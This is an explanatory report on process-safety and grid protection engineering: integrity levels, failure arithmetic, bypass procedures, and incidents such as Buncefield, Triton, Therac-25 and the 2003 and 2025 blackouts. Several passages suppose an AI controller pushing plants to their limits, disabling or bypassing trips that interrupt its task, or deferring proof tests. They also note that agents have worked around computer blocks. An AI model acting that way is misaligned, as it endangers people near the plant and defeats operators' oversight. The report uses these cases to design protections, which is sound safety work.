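The chain fails if the sensors, the logic solver or the valves fail. When each failure is unlikely, engineers can estimate the chain's probability of failure by adding the three probabilities.

### Integrity levels and the arithmetic of a hidden failure

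The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems generally, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Both grade a safety function by its *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a trip that rarely has to act, the level depends on the *average probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that the trip will not work when it is needed. If the safety function has to act continuously, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

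| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, if in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The failures that matter most are *dangerous undetected failures*, which would stop the trip from working but are not detected by the equipment's self-checks. For example, if a valve seizes open, nobody knows until the plant needs it to close or someone carries out a *proof test*, a deliberate check that the trip still works.

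Suppose one channel, meaning one complete path from sensor to valve, has such failures at a rate $\lambda$ of one in a million hours. The chance that it has failed grows from zero just after a test to about $\lambda\tau$ just before the next one, where $\tau$ is the time between tests. The average is half of that. With yearly tests, or 8,760 hours,

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 8760}{2} \approx 0.0044$$

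or 4.4 in 1,000, which is within SIL 2. It also means that the channel is out of action, without anyone knowing, for an average of 38 hours a year.

Nearly every proof test finds nothing wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD* that an example component would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. A plant with 25 such components should still expect a failed test about every two years.

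### Redundancy, voting and shared causes

If either of two channels can stop the plant alone, the trip fails only when both channels have failed. The probability of that at time $t$ after a test is $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$ over the test interval $\tau$, or about 2.6 in 100,000. In theory, adding the second channel raises the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

But this assumes that the channels fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish sudden shocks that disable several components at once from shared stresses, such as heat, humidity or vibration, that disable them over a period of time. A simple way to allow for both is to assume that a share $\beta$ of dangerous failures disables every channel together:

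$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

With $\beta$ at 5%, the first term is 0.2 in 10,000 and the second is 2.2 in 10,000. Shared causes now account for about 90% of the total, and the trip is SIL 3. Adding a third identical channel would barely help, because the second term does not depend on the number of channels. A different type of sensor might help more, if it reduced $\beta$.

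If either of two channels can trip the plant, a false alarm in either one shuts it down. *Two-out-of-three voting* trips the plant only when at least two of three channels signal a trip, so a single false alarm does not cause a shutdown and the other two channels can still trip the plant if one fails.

| Arrangement | Can one false reading trip the plant? | PFD if failures are independent | PFD with 5% common cause |
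|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Yes | 44 in 10,000 | not applicable |
| Either of two | Yes | 0.26 in 10,000 | 2.4 in 10,000 |
| Two of three | No | 0.77 in 10,000 | 2.9 in 10,000 |

Two-out-of-three voting triples the risk from independent failures compared with a simple pair, because the failure of any of three pairs of channels would disable the trip. The difference in total risk is small once common causes are included, and the plant has far fewer needless shutdowns with voting.

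In the trip that The 61508 Association analysed, the valves contributed 75% of the total probability of failure on demand of 1.4 in 1,000, the sensors nearly all the rest, and the logic solver less than 0.2%. That last figure covers only random hardware failures, not mistakes in the logic solver's program or changes made by an intruder, for which there is no comparable failure rate.

### How much credit each layer gets

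*Layer of protection analysis* is a simplified method for deciding how reliable a trip needs to be. Kazarians and Busby describe it as widely used in the process industry (*Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*). Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would begin, then multiply by the probability that each other independent layer fails to stop it. If the result is higher than the frequency they will tolerate, the trip must be reliable enough to reduce it to that level.

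Safety analysts in process plants give the ordinary control system very little credit for reducing risk. According to a podcast by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, the safety standard IEC 61511 lets them assume that the control system reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most, and limits how many times they can count it in one scenario. A standby copy of the control computer does not count as redundancy. A screening table in a book from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers likewise lists a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10 for ordinary control and 1 in 100 for a relief valve.

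Suppose a cooling fault would start to overpressurise a vessel once every two years, and the plant's owners will tolerate a rupture once in 100,000 years. With credit for ordinary control and a relief valve, the frequency is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0005 \text{ per year}$$

or once in 2,000 years. The trip must reduce this by a factor of 50, which calls for SIL 1.

If the pressure rises equally often because an AI controller pushes the vessel too hard, the factor of 0.1 no longer applies, because ordinary control cannot count as protection against an event it caused. The trip must then reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which requires SIL 2. The cap of ten also means that even an excellent AI controller cannot be credited with more risk reduction than the program it replaced.

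### What a reckless controller does to the arithmetic

A trip's PFD says little about how often accidents will happen unless engineers also know the *demand rate*, which is how often the plant needs the trip. At one demand in ten years, the single channel gives

$$0.1 \times 0.0044 = 0.00044 \text{ hazardous events per year}$$

or 4.4 in 10,000 years, before counting any later layer such as a relief valve. A controller that repeatedly drives the plant into its limits raises this number even if it never touches the safety system.

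The increase has a ceiling. Lundteigen (2024), in *Cought in the middle*, modelled a channel with this same failure rate and test interval, and found that the hazard rate climbs with the demand rate and then levels off at the channel's own failure rate. Under near-constant demand, almost every hidden failure leads to an accident before a test can find it, but each failure can cause only one accident before someone repairs it. If demands arrive at random at a rate $d$, the hazard rate is

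$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{1 - e^{-d\tau}}{d\tau}\right)$$

where the part in brackets is the chance that a demand comes before the next test.

| Demands on the trip | Hazardous events in 10,000 years, demand rate × PFD | Hazardous events in 10,000 years, allowing for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| One a year | 44 | 32 |
| 10 a year | 438 | 79 |
| 100 a year | 4,380 | 87 |
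| Constant | no limit | 88 |

The ceiling is 8.8 events in 1,000 years, twenty times the rate at one demand a decade. Most of the increase occurs by ten demands a year, so a controller can eliminate nearly all of the benefit of proof testing without causing demands at an extreme rate.

IEC 61511 puts a trip in *low-demand* mode if the plant needs it no more than once a year and in *high-demand* mode if it is needed more often. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the distinction somewhat arbitrary, but it has practical consequences. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* allows the simple PFD formula only for low demand. A single channel with one dangerous failure in a million hours is SIL 2 by its PFD but only SIL 1 by its hourly failure rate. A SIL 2 trip is also required to tolerate one hardware fault only if it is in high-demand mode.

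Changing the controller can therefore make a trip fail to meet its standard, even if the trip itself is unchanged. Lundteigen's example is a valve that opens to relieve gas into a flare system. The valve's trip is low-demand when a working pressure controller is in front of it, but high-demand without one.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, calculated how the demand rate affects the requirements for a similar flare system if the owners keep the same accident target. At two demands a year, the trip needs a PFD of 5 in 1,000 and about four proof tests a year. At 20 demands a year, it needs a PFD of 5 in 10,000, which is SIL 3, and a test about every ten days. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because the tests wear the equipment. Frequent trips would presumably wear it too. They suggest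 counting each successful trip as a test, though the industry has no agreed way to do this.

A second channel is a better remedy. If 5% of failures disable both channels through a common cause, a pair under constant demand gives about 5 hazardous events in 10,000 years, close to the single channel's rate at one demand a decade. Operators can also reduce the demand rate by taking an AI controller out of service after each trip until someone finds the cause. Without that rule, the controller could use trips as a routine way to end experiments.

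### Proof tests and bypasses

Real proof tests miss some hidden failures, although the formulas above assume that they find every one. Closing a valve shows that it moves, but not that it seals, and in the data that The 61508 Association used, internal leaks made up 15% of valve failures. When the analysis assumed that tests found 85% of valve failures and 90% of sensor failures, the trip's risk reduction fell from a factor of 717 to 295.

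Engineers sometimes have to *bypass* a trip, deliberately disabling it to test a sensor, repair a valve or start the plant. While bypassed, the trip has a 100% probability of failure. The pair of channels described above has a PFD of 2.4 in 10,000, equivalent to about two hours out of action a year, so bypassing the whole trip for two hours a year would double the PFD.

The average PFD also depends on how the plant handles repairs. Lundteigen and Rausand considered a pair of channels with month-long repairs, ignoring common-cause failures. Disconnecting both channels to repair one adds 1.46 in 1,000 to the average PFD, more than 50 times the contribution from hidden failures. Isolating only the broken channel adds about 4 in 100,000, and stopping the plant during the repair adds nothing.

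A sound bypass procedure gives each bypass a named approver, a reason and an expiry time. While the trip is bypassed, the procedure provides some other protection, such as a person watching an independent gauge, and keeps an alarm on until the trip is back in service. Someone other than the person who did the work then confirms that the trip has been restored. An AI controller should not be able to set or extend a bypass. It should not be the approver either, because it would have a reason to approve bypassing a trip that keeps interrupting production.

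### Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, causing an explosion and a fire that burned for five days. More than 40 people were injured, but no one died. *Buncefield*, the official account published by the regulators (the Competent Authority) in 2011 after the criminal trials, traces the overflow to the failure of two layers of protection that were supposed to be independent.

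The first layer was the tank's level gauge, which stuck at 3.05 a.m. while petrol was still flowing in. The control room had three high-level alarms for the tank, but all three used that gauge, so none sounded. The second layer was a separate high-level switch that should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did not work. Petrol had begun to spill from the roof of the tank by 5.37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour ignited just after 6.

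The switch had a test lever that was raised to imitate a full tank and returned to horizontal to put the switch back into service. The lever could also sit below horizontal, a position that disabled the switch and was useful only on switches that detect low levels. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor's staff seem to have thought it was there to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. A proof test normally resets the chance of a hidden failure to zero, but this test could introduce one, because the lever could stay in the disabled position or drop into it afterwards.

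The gauge had already stuck 14 times in just over three months. Staff often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and did not always record the fault. The depot had also used the same tank for about three months in 2004 when it knew that the previous switch did not work. It ran another busy tank without a working switch for at least nine months. A switch that is out of action for nine months of a year has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 75% for that year, whatever its failure rate.

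The Competent Authority found that each layer's weakness had increased reliance on the other, and that managers never examined the two together. Supervisors also used the alarms to control routine filling, and sometimes let the level rise past the highest alarm because storage space was short. They had turned a protective limit into an operating target, and an AI controller rewarded for throughput might do the same. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal and, unlike the padlock, works even if nobody on site understands its purpose.

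### Triton

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved from the company's office network through the plant's control network to its safety controllers, where they installed software that gave them complete remote control. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

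According to the indictment summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the Triton malware was meant to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. Instead, it caused a fault that led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. The FBI notes that the controllers detected an anomaly because Triton had bugs. The plant's fail-safe response worked, but it depended on the attackers' mistake.

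Redundancy offers little protection against this kind of failure. Someone who can alter one safety controller over a network can probably alter identical ones, so the common-cause share is closer to 100% than to 5%.

An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes American analysts who pointed out that disabling a safety system does not by itself make a plant malfunction. The damage comes when something disturbs the process while the safety system is disabled. An attacker has to arrange both, but a reckless agent might do both without planning to, if it disabled a trip that kept interrupting its task and then kept doing whatever had caused the trips. No published case shows an agent doing this in a process plant, although agents have worked around blocks on computer systems in much the same way.

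The FBI recommends putting safety controllers on an isolated network and using a one-way gateway for any data that other systems need from them. The computers that program the controllers should connect to nothing else. The controllers also have a physical key switch, and operators should get an alarm whenever the key is in the position that permits programming. These measures were designed to stop intruders, but they restrict an AI agent equally well, because software cannot turn a key. They also make the no-bypass condition believable in a plant, because if the only connection carries data outwards, nobody has to predict what the agent might try to send in.

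### The December 2025 principles

On 3 December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies, from countries including Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom, published joint principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. According to the principles, AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on their own and can produce plausible but false information.

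This would keep a language model out of the chain from sensor to valve but still allow AI in ordinary control. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They want each plant to set thresholds at which it returns to conventional automation or manual control, and they prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI permanent access to it. They are less strict about small predictive models, and list "maintaining a known safe state" as a possible use for them in local controllers.

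The principles are voluntary, and companies are already going further. Lee (2026) reports in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial firms are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such sites, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

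It is also hard to say which decisions are safety decisions. The principles list optimising maintenance schedules as one use of language models. If a model postponed a trip's yearly proof test by a year to avoid lost production, the single channel's PFD would double to 8.8 in 1,000, even though the model had sent no command to any equipment. Plants that want to follow the advice should therefore not let the AI set test dates, approve bypasses or control the trip itself.

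## Protective devices that software cannot override

Intruders can reprogram the logic solver in a process plant's trip, as the Triton attack showed. Other protective devices contain no computer. In many of them, the dangerous condition supplies the force that operates the device, so they need no command or power supply.

### What drives each device

In a *spring-loaded relief valve*, a spring holds a disc against an opening in a vessel. The fluid pushes back with a force equal to its pressure times the area of the opening. If the opening measures 5 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 500 newtons, the valve starts to open at 10 bar and closes again when the pressure falls. A *rupture disc* is a thin sheet, usually of metal, that bursts at a chosen pressure. It opens very quickly but cannot close, so the plant has to stop while someone replaces it.

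A *mechanical overspeed trip* is driven by the turbine's own rotation. A spring holds a small weight inside the spinning shaft, and the force needed to hold it there rises with the square of the speed. At 10% above normal speed, the force is 21% higher. In a trip set for that speed, the weight then moves outwards and strikes a lever, which releases a latch and lets the steam valve shut.

A *fuse* contains a metal strip that melts when too much current heats it. Doubling the current produces four times the heat.

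A *relay* is a switch that an electromagnet closes and a spring opens. In a *hardwired relay interlock*, the circuit that starts a machine runs through one or more relays. For example, a chiller's starting circuit might include a relay that closes only while flowing water pushes a paddle in the pipe. Without flow, the relay stays open and a start command has no effect.

Reactor *control rods* stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In most pressurised water reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and gravity pulls them in within a few seconds when the current stops.

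A *mechanical stop* is a solid block that limits how far a part can travel, such as how far a valve can open. The metal must be strong enough to withstand the full force of the motor pushing against it.

### The test for membership

A device belongs in this group only if no command, update or network message can change what it does. Engineers can check this by asking what someone who controlled every computer on the site could do to the device. They have to ask this about what triggers the device as well as the movement that follows.

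| Device | What decides when it acts | Can software change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve, rupture disc, fuse, mechanical overspeed trip | Pressure, current or speed | No |
| Mechanical stop | The position of the block | No |
| Relay interlock wired to a flow switch | Water flow | No |
| Control rods with a digital protection system | The system's program, or a power failure | Yes, if the program fails to cut the power |
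| Digital protective relay | Settings and firmware | Yes |
| Speed limit in a motor drive | Settings and firmware | Yes |

Many devices that engineers call hardwired fail this test, because "hardwired" may describe only the cable. On a power grid, a *protective relay* detects a fault and signals a circuit breaker to open. Older relays used magnets, springs and moving discs, but a modern relay is a small computer with adjustable settings and often a network port. Many newer turbines likewise have electronic overspeed trips.

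Motor drives have changed in the same way. A *variable-frequency drive* sets a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electricity supply. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, point out that engineers configure many newer drives with a software tool, so an intruder could change the settings through a maintenance contractor's computer. They suggest choosing a drive with physical switches for its settings, or a plain motor starter with no speed control. The switches prevent an intruder from changing the settings through software, but a drive with switches still runs firmware and would fail a strict version of the test.

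### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with an electron beam that magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the target in its path, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

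The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of these protections in the later Therac-25 and relied more on software. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the 11 Therac-25s in use.

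On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. One part of the program then positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and the software did not check that the two matched.

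The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in a small area in less than a second. The beam was so intense that it saturated the dose sensors, and the screen showed an underdose. The operator was used to harmless stops and pressed the key to continue, which fired the beam again. The patient died five months later. The same fault occurred again at the clinic in April, and a second patient died.

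A protective device has to act before harm occurs, but the machine shut itself off only after about 0.3 seconds, when the harm was already done.

The Therac-20 had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, when new students were practising on it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the error was only a nuisance and nobody had investigated. An interlock that works well can hide a dangerous fault in the controller. Operators who install an AI controller should therefore record and investigate every blown fuse and every time a relief valve opens.

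The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure the Therac-25's safety, and required an interlock on the turntable. The manufacturer, AECL, also added a circuit to stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner call this circuit essentially a hardware interlock, but the FDA had to ask AECL for details of its "software portion". Leveson and Turner advise keeping the standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson found that companies were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controlled those that remained.

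### Aurora and Stuxnet

A generator's voltage must rise and fall in step with the grid's before the two are connected. If the breaker between them closes at the wrong moment, the grid jerks the heavy rotor into alignment. According to the relay manufacturer SEL, protective relays allow the connection only when quantities such as frequency and voltage match within a preset tolerance.

In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory simulated an attack of this kind in the Aurora test. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) explains that they assumed an attacker had already defeated the relay's synchronism check. No other device kept the breaker open, so they could open and close it several times. This wrecked a 3.8 MVA diesel generator through what the electricity research institute EPRI describes as high mechanical stress.

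GE's remedy uses its own digital relays. A second relay gives an attacker more to defeat, but it would fail the membership test too. An older relay without software would pass, though it would still depend on correct wiring. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues) describes a Canadian generator that was connected exactly half a cycle out of step with no attacker involved. A wiring error had inverted the voltage signal that fed the automatic synchroniser, the operators' dial and the check relay.

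Stuxnet was malware that targeted centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The Langner Group's *To kill a centrifuge* explains that Stuxnet manipulated process pressure and rotor speed to exploit the fragility of the fast-spinning rotors. The centrifuges had vibration sensors that could trigger a shutdown, but their signal went to a computer monitoring system, so the malware could reach this protection. An early version of Stuxnet appears to have exploited the emergency response, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*.

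Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) lists Stuxnet as a possible cause, though this type of centrifuge often broke anyway. A physical speed limit would have blocked only part of the attack, since the malware could also cause damage through pressure.

### Designing out the worst consequence

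In *cyber-informed engineering*, engineers look for changes to the physical design that would limit the damage if an attacker took over the controls. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* (2023) tells engineers to begin with the functions whose failure would be catastrophic. They list the worst physical consequences, work out how a digital fault or attack could cause each one, and look for ways to prevent it or reduce its severity. At first they can ignore how likely each event is. The method suits AI controllers because engineers don't have to predict why a controller might send a dangerous command.

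Lampe and Gold describe three ways to do this. Engineers can replace a digital function with a physical one, add a physical device that works alongside it, or put a physical limit behind the limit in software. Some measures called engineered controls would not pass the membership test. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, which summarizes a database of such controls, includes some that act at the "algorithmic" level. These may still be useful, but an attacker who can rewrite the algorithm can remove them.

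*Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) includes an exercise about a fictional water utility. The utility's staff drive for up to two hours to reach remote pumping stations, so it plans to control the pumps from the cloud. It can tolerate losing a station for less than a day, but not damage to equipment. Ideally, its protections would rely on physics, have no network connection and be easy to check without a computer. Participants design the protections themselves, and the figures below are one possible answer.

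### A pump that cannot burst its pipe

Suppose the pipe leaving a station is rated for 10 bar. A tank supplies the pump with water at no more than 3 bar, because the tank overflows when the water is about 30 metres above the pump. At normal speed, the pump adds at most 6 bar, which happens when the outlet is closed. The added pressure rises with the square of the speed, so the highest steady pressure in the pipe is

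$$p_{\max} = 3 + 6\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^2 \text{ bar}$$

where $n$ is the pump's speed and $n_0$ its normal speed.

| Design | Highest speed | Highest steady pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-frequency drive, software limit intact | 100% | 9.0 bar |
| Same drive after someone raises the limit | 120% | 11.6 bar |
| Motor connected directly to the mains | About 102% | 9.2 bar |

In the redesign, the utility removes the drive and connects the motor directly to the mains. The mains frequency now sets the motor's speed, with an assumed variation of up to 2%. The AI controller can only start or stop the pump, and neither command can produce a steady pressure above the pipe's rating. The utility could instead keep the drive and fit a smaller pump, but it would have to know the fastest the motor could physically run, whatever the drive's settings.

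The new design wastes energy. If the town needs only 3 bar of extra pressure at night and the pump adds 5.5 bar, a valve has to dissipate about 45% of the energy the pump adds to the water. Saving that energy may have been the main reason for installing a drive or an AI controller.

The calculation also covers only steady pressure. When moving water stops suddenly, it produces a surge of roughly

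$$\Delta p = \rho\, c\, \Delta v$$

where $\rho$ is the water's density, $c$ the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and $\Delta v$ the change in the water's speed. With a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, suddenly stopping water that is moving at 1 metre per second adds about 10 bar. A controller that can only switch the pump on and off might still damage the pipe. The utility could add a surge tank, or a flywheel that makes the pump slow down gradually. A hardwired timer could prevent rapid restarts.

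Nothing in this design stops the controller from leaving the pump off. The utility can accept that only because its staff still know how to run the station by hand.

### Where physical protection runs out

Each device usually protects against one kind of danger. The pumping stations in the exercise also add chemicals to the water, and a pressure limit would not prevent a wrong dose. The chemical equipment now has only local, analogue controls, but the utility may automate it later. It would then need separate protection, such as a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount.

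Engineers also size a device for the faults they foresee. In an example from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a fault could send 27.44 cubic feet of gas a minute into a system rated for 50 pounds per square inch. The relief valve can release about 53 cubic feet a minute. If a later change to the plant doubled the fault flow to nearly 55, the valve would open as designed, but the pressure could still exceed the limit. An oversized valve may open and close rapidly and damage itself, so fitting a huge one is not a good solution.

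People can still defeat these devices. Someone may shut the isolation valve beneath a relief valve for maintenance and forget to reopen it, or replace a fuse that keeps blowing with a larger one. Corrosion can also stop a valve from opening. Idaho National Laboratory asks plant operators how they will detect the gradual weakening of protections and workarounds that make those protections useless. The rule against letting an AI approve bypasses should therefore also cover maintenance orders for a technician to isolate a valve.

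Lampe and Gold add that physical protections are hard to apply widely, because engineers usually design each one for a specific situation. Most purely digital harm has no equivalent protection. A disk draws much the same current whether an agent is deleting the right files or the wrong ones, so a fuse cannot block only the wrong deletions. An unplugged backup disk does count as a device that software cannot override, since no command can erase it. It can restore deleted files, but it cannot bring back data that an agent has already sent to someone else.

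## When the protective action causes the damage

A trip protects a plant only if the plant has a safe state to go to. A furnace cools down once its fuel is shut off, but a power grid has no safe state because its customers always need electricity. Cutting a hospital's supply, for example, endangers patients unless another source takes over at once. An aircraft in flight has no safe state either, because it has to keep flying until it lands.

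When a relay disconnects an overloaded power line, it protects that line, but customers go on using as much power as before, so the remaining lines have to carry more.

### How correct trips combine

Suppose five identical lines carry 1,000 MW into a city, and each has a relay that disconnects it if it carries more than 240 MW for a second or two. One line touches a tree and trips. The other four now carry 250 MW each, so another relay soon disconnects its line. When one of $n$ lines trips, the load on each of the others rises by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, so each trip increases the load by a larger factor than the one before.

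| Lines still connected | Load on each | Demand to cut to stop the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 MW | None |
| 4 | 250 MW | 40 MW |
| 3 | 333 MW | 280 MW |
| 2 | 500 MW | 520 MW |
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 760 MW |

The whole city loses power even though every relay works correctly, so more reliable relays would not help. Cutting 4% of demand immediately after the first trip would have kept the rest supplied, but after the second trip the cut has to be seven times as large.

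### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a cascade of this kind blacked out an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to lines in Ohio that touched untrimmed trees while the local utility's alarm system was not working. Other lines then had to carry more power.

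Many of those lines had *impedance relays*, which divide the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio falls. The relay's "zone 3" setting covers faults far beyond the end of its own line, as a backup in case equipment nearer the fault does not act. In zone 3, the relay normally waits one or two seconds before tripping.

A severe overload can produce the same reading as a distant short circuit. If the voltage drops to 90% of normal while the current doubles, the ratio of voltage to current falls to 45% of its usual value. At 4.05 p.m., a zone 3 relay disconnected Sammis-Star, an important Ohio line that had no fault. Within five minutes, zone 3 relays and others set to act like them had disconnected 13 more major lines. The Task Force found that all of these relays "operated according to their settings". By 4.13, more than 500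 generating units had stopped.

Slower trips might have limited the blackout. An overloaded line takes many minutes to heat up and sag far enough to touch something, and one Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rated load. The Task Force estimated that without the fast trips, the grid might have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour, possibly long enough for someone to recognise the problem and cut demand. It concluded that the relays greatly widened and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it.

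Some trips also helped contain the blackout. They separated most of New England from the unstable area, and that region kept its power because it had enough generation of its own and automatic equipment quickly cut some demand.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

High voltage spread the failure in the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. In its final report, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generator disconnections. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, this was the first blackout on continental Europe's main grid to involve both cascading generator disconnections and rising voltage.

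Voltage rises when power lines carry less power, and many generators help to hold it down. Disconnecting a generator can therefore raise the voltage for those still connected and bring them closer to their voltage limits. Power Peak Digest, summarising the expert panel's earlier factual report, describes sudden trips of more than 2.5 GW of generation, after which the voltage on the 400 kV network passed 435 kV and more generators disconnected. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* adds that inverter protection also disconnected rooftop solar units.

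The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity (POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*). Digital Substation reports that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E's president said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing.

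Cutting demand, the remedy for Ohio's overloaded lines, could have made this problem worse because it reduces the flow of power, which tends to push the voltage up further.

### Data centres that disconnect together

On 10 July 2024, the protection systems of data centres in Virginia took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, traces the event to a failed lightning arrester on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, in case the fault was temporary. The original fault and these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's own protection cleared every fault properly.

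Data centres use batteries to cover short dips. Some also count the dips and typically switch to backup power after three in one minute, which Bauer (2025) describes as a "3 strikes you're out" approach. The switch is latched, so the data centre stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

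The counters were reasonable for each building, and so was the reconnection scheme for the line, but nobody had coordinated the two. NERC's timings show that no minute contained more than four dips, so counters with a threshold of five would not have acted.

The loss of demand raised frequency and voltage. Neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage. A much larger loss could push voltage high enough to trip generators, as in Spain.

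A larger loss came two years later, on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power after another 230 kV fault in the same region (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). PJM, the regional grid operator, called it the largest such event in its history. The event caused large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant reliability problems.

Regulators are now limiting when data centres may disconnect. NERC issued an alert on large computing loads in May 2026, and in July the Texas utility regulator approved rules for data centres there (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). A week later, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year (FERC, 2026, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals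 in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

As of October, NERC's draft standards covered computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). That threshold may be too high. Inside Climate News' *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* reports that 60 data centres dropped off the grid in 2024, an average of 25 MW each. Many sites of that size could fall outside the rules unless several share one connection.

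### Making trips work together

A *ride-through requirement* obliges equipment to stay connected during disturbances up to a stated depth and duration. A trip must then come soon enough to protect the equipment, but not so soon that it endangers the grid. The drawback for data centres is that a disturbance reaches further into the building before the protection acts. Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, acknowledges in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that some existing sites cannot meet such a requirement. PJM (2026) proposes to give existing sites time to comply, but only 90 days if they are contributing to problems such as voltage instability.

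*Coordinated settings* make the device nearest a fault act first, and the others act only if that is not enough. Savalia points out that data centres have thousands of nearly identical protective devices without coordinated settings. Companies have copied the same designs from site to site, so their equipment tends to trip together. Savalia also asks grid companies to publish their reconnection sequences, since data centre operators cannot plan for sequences they do not know about.

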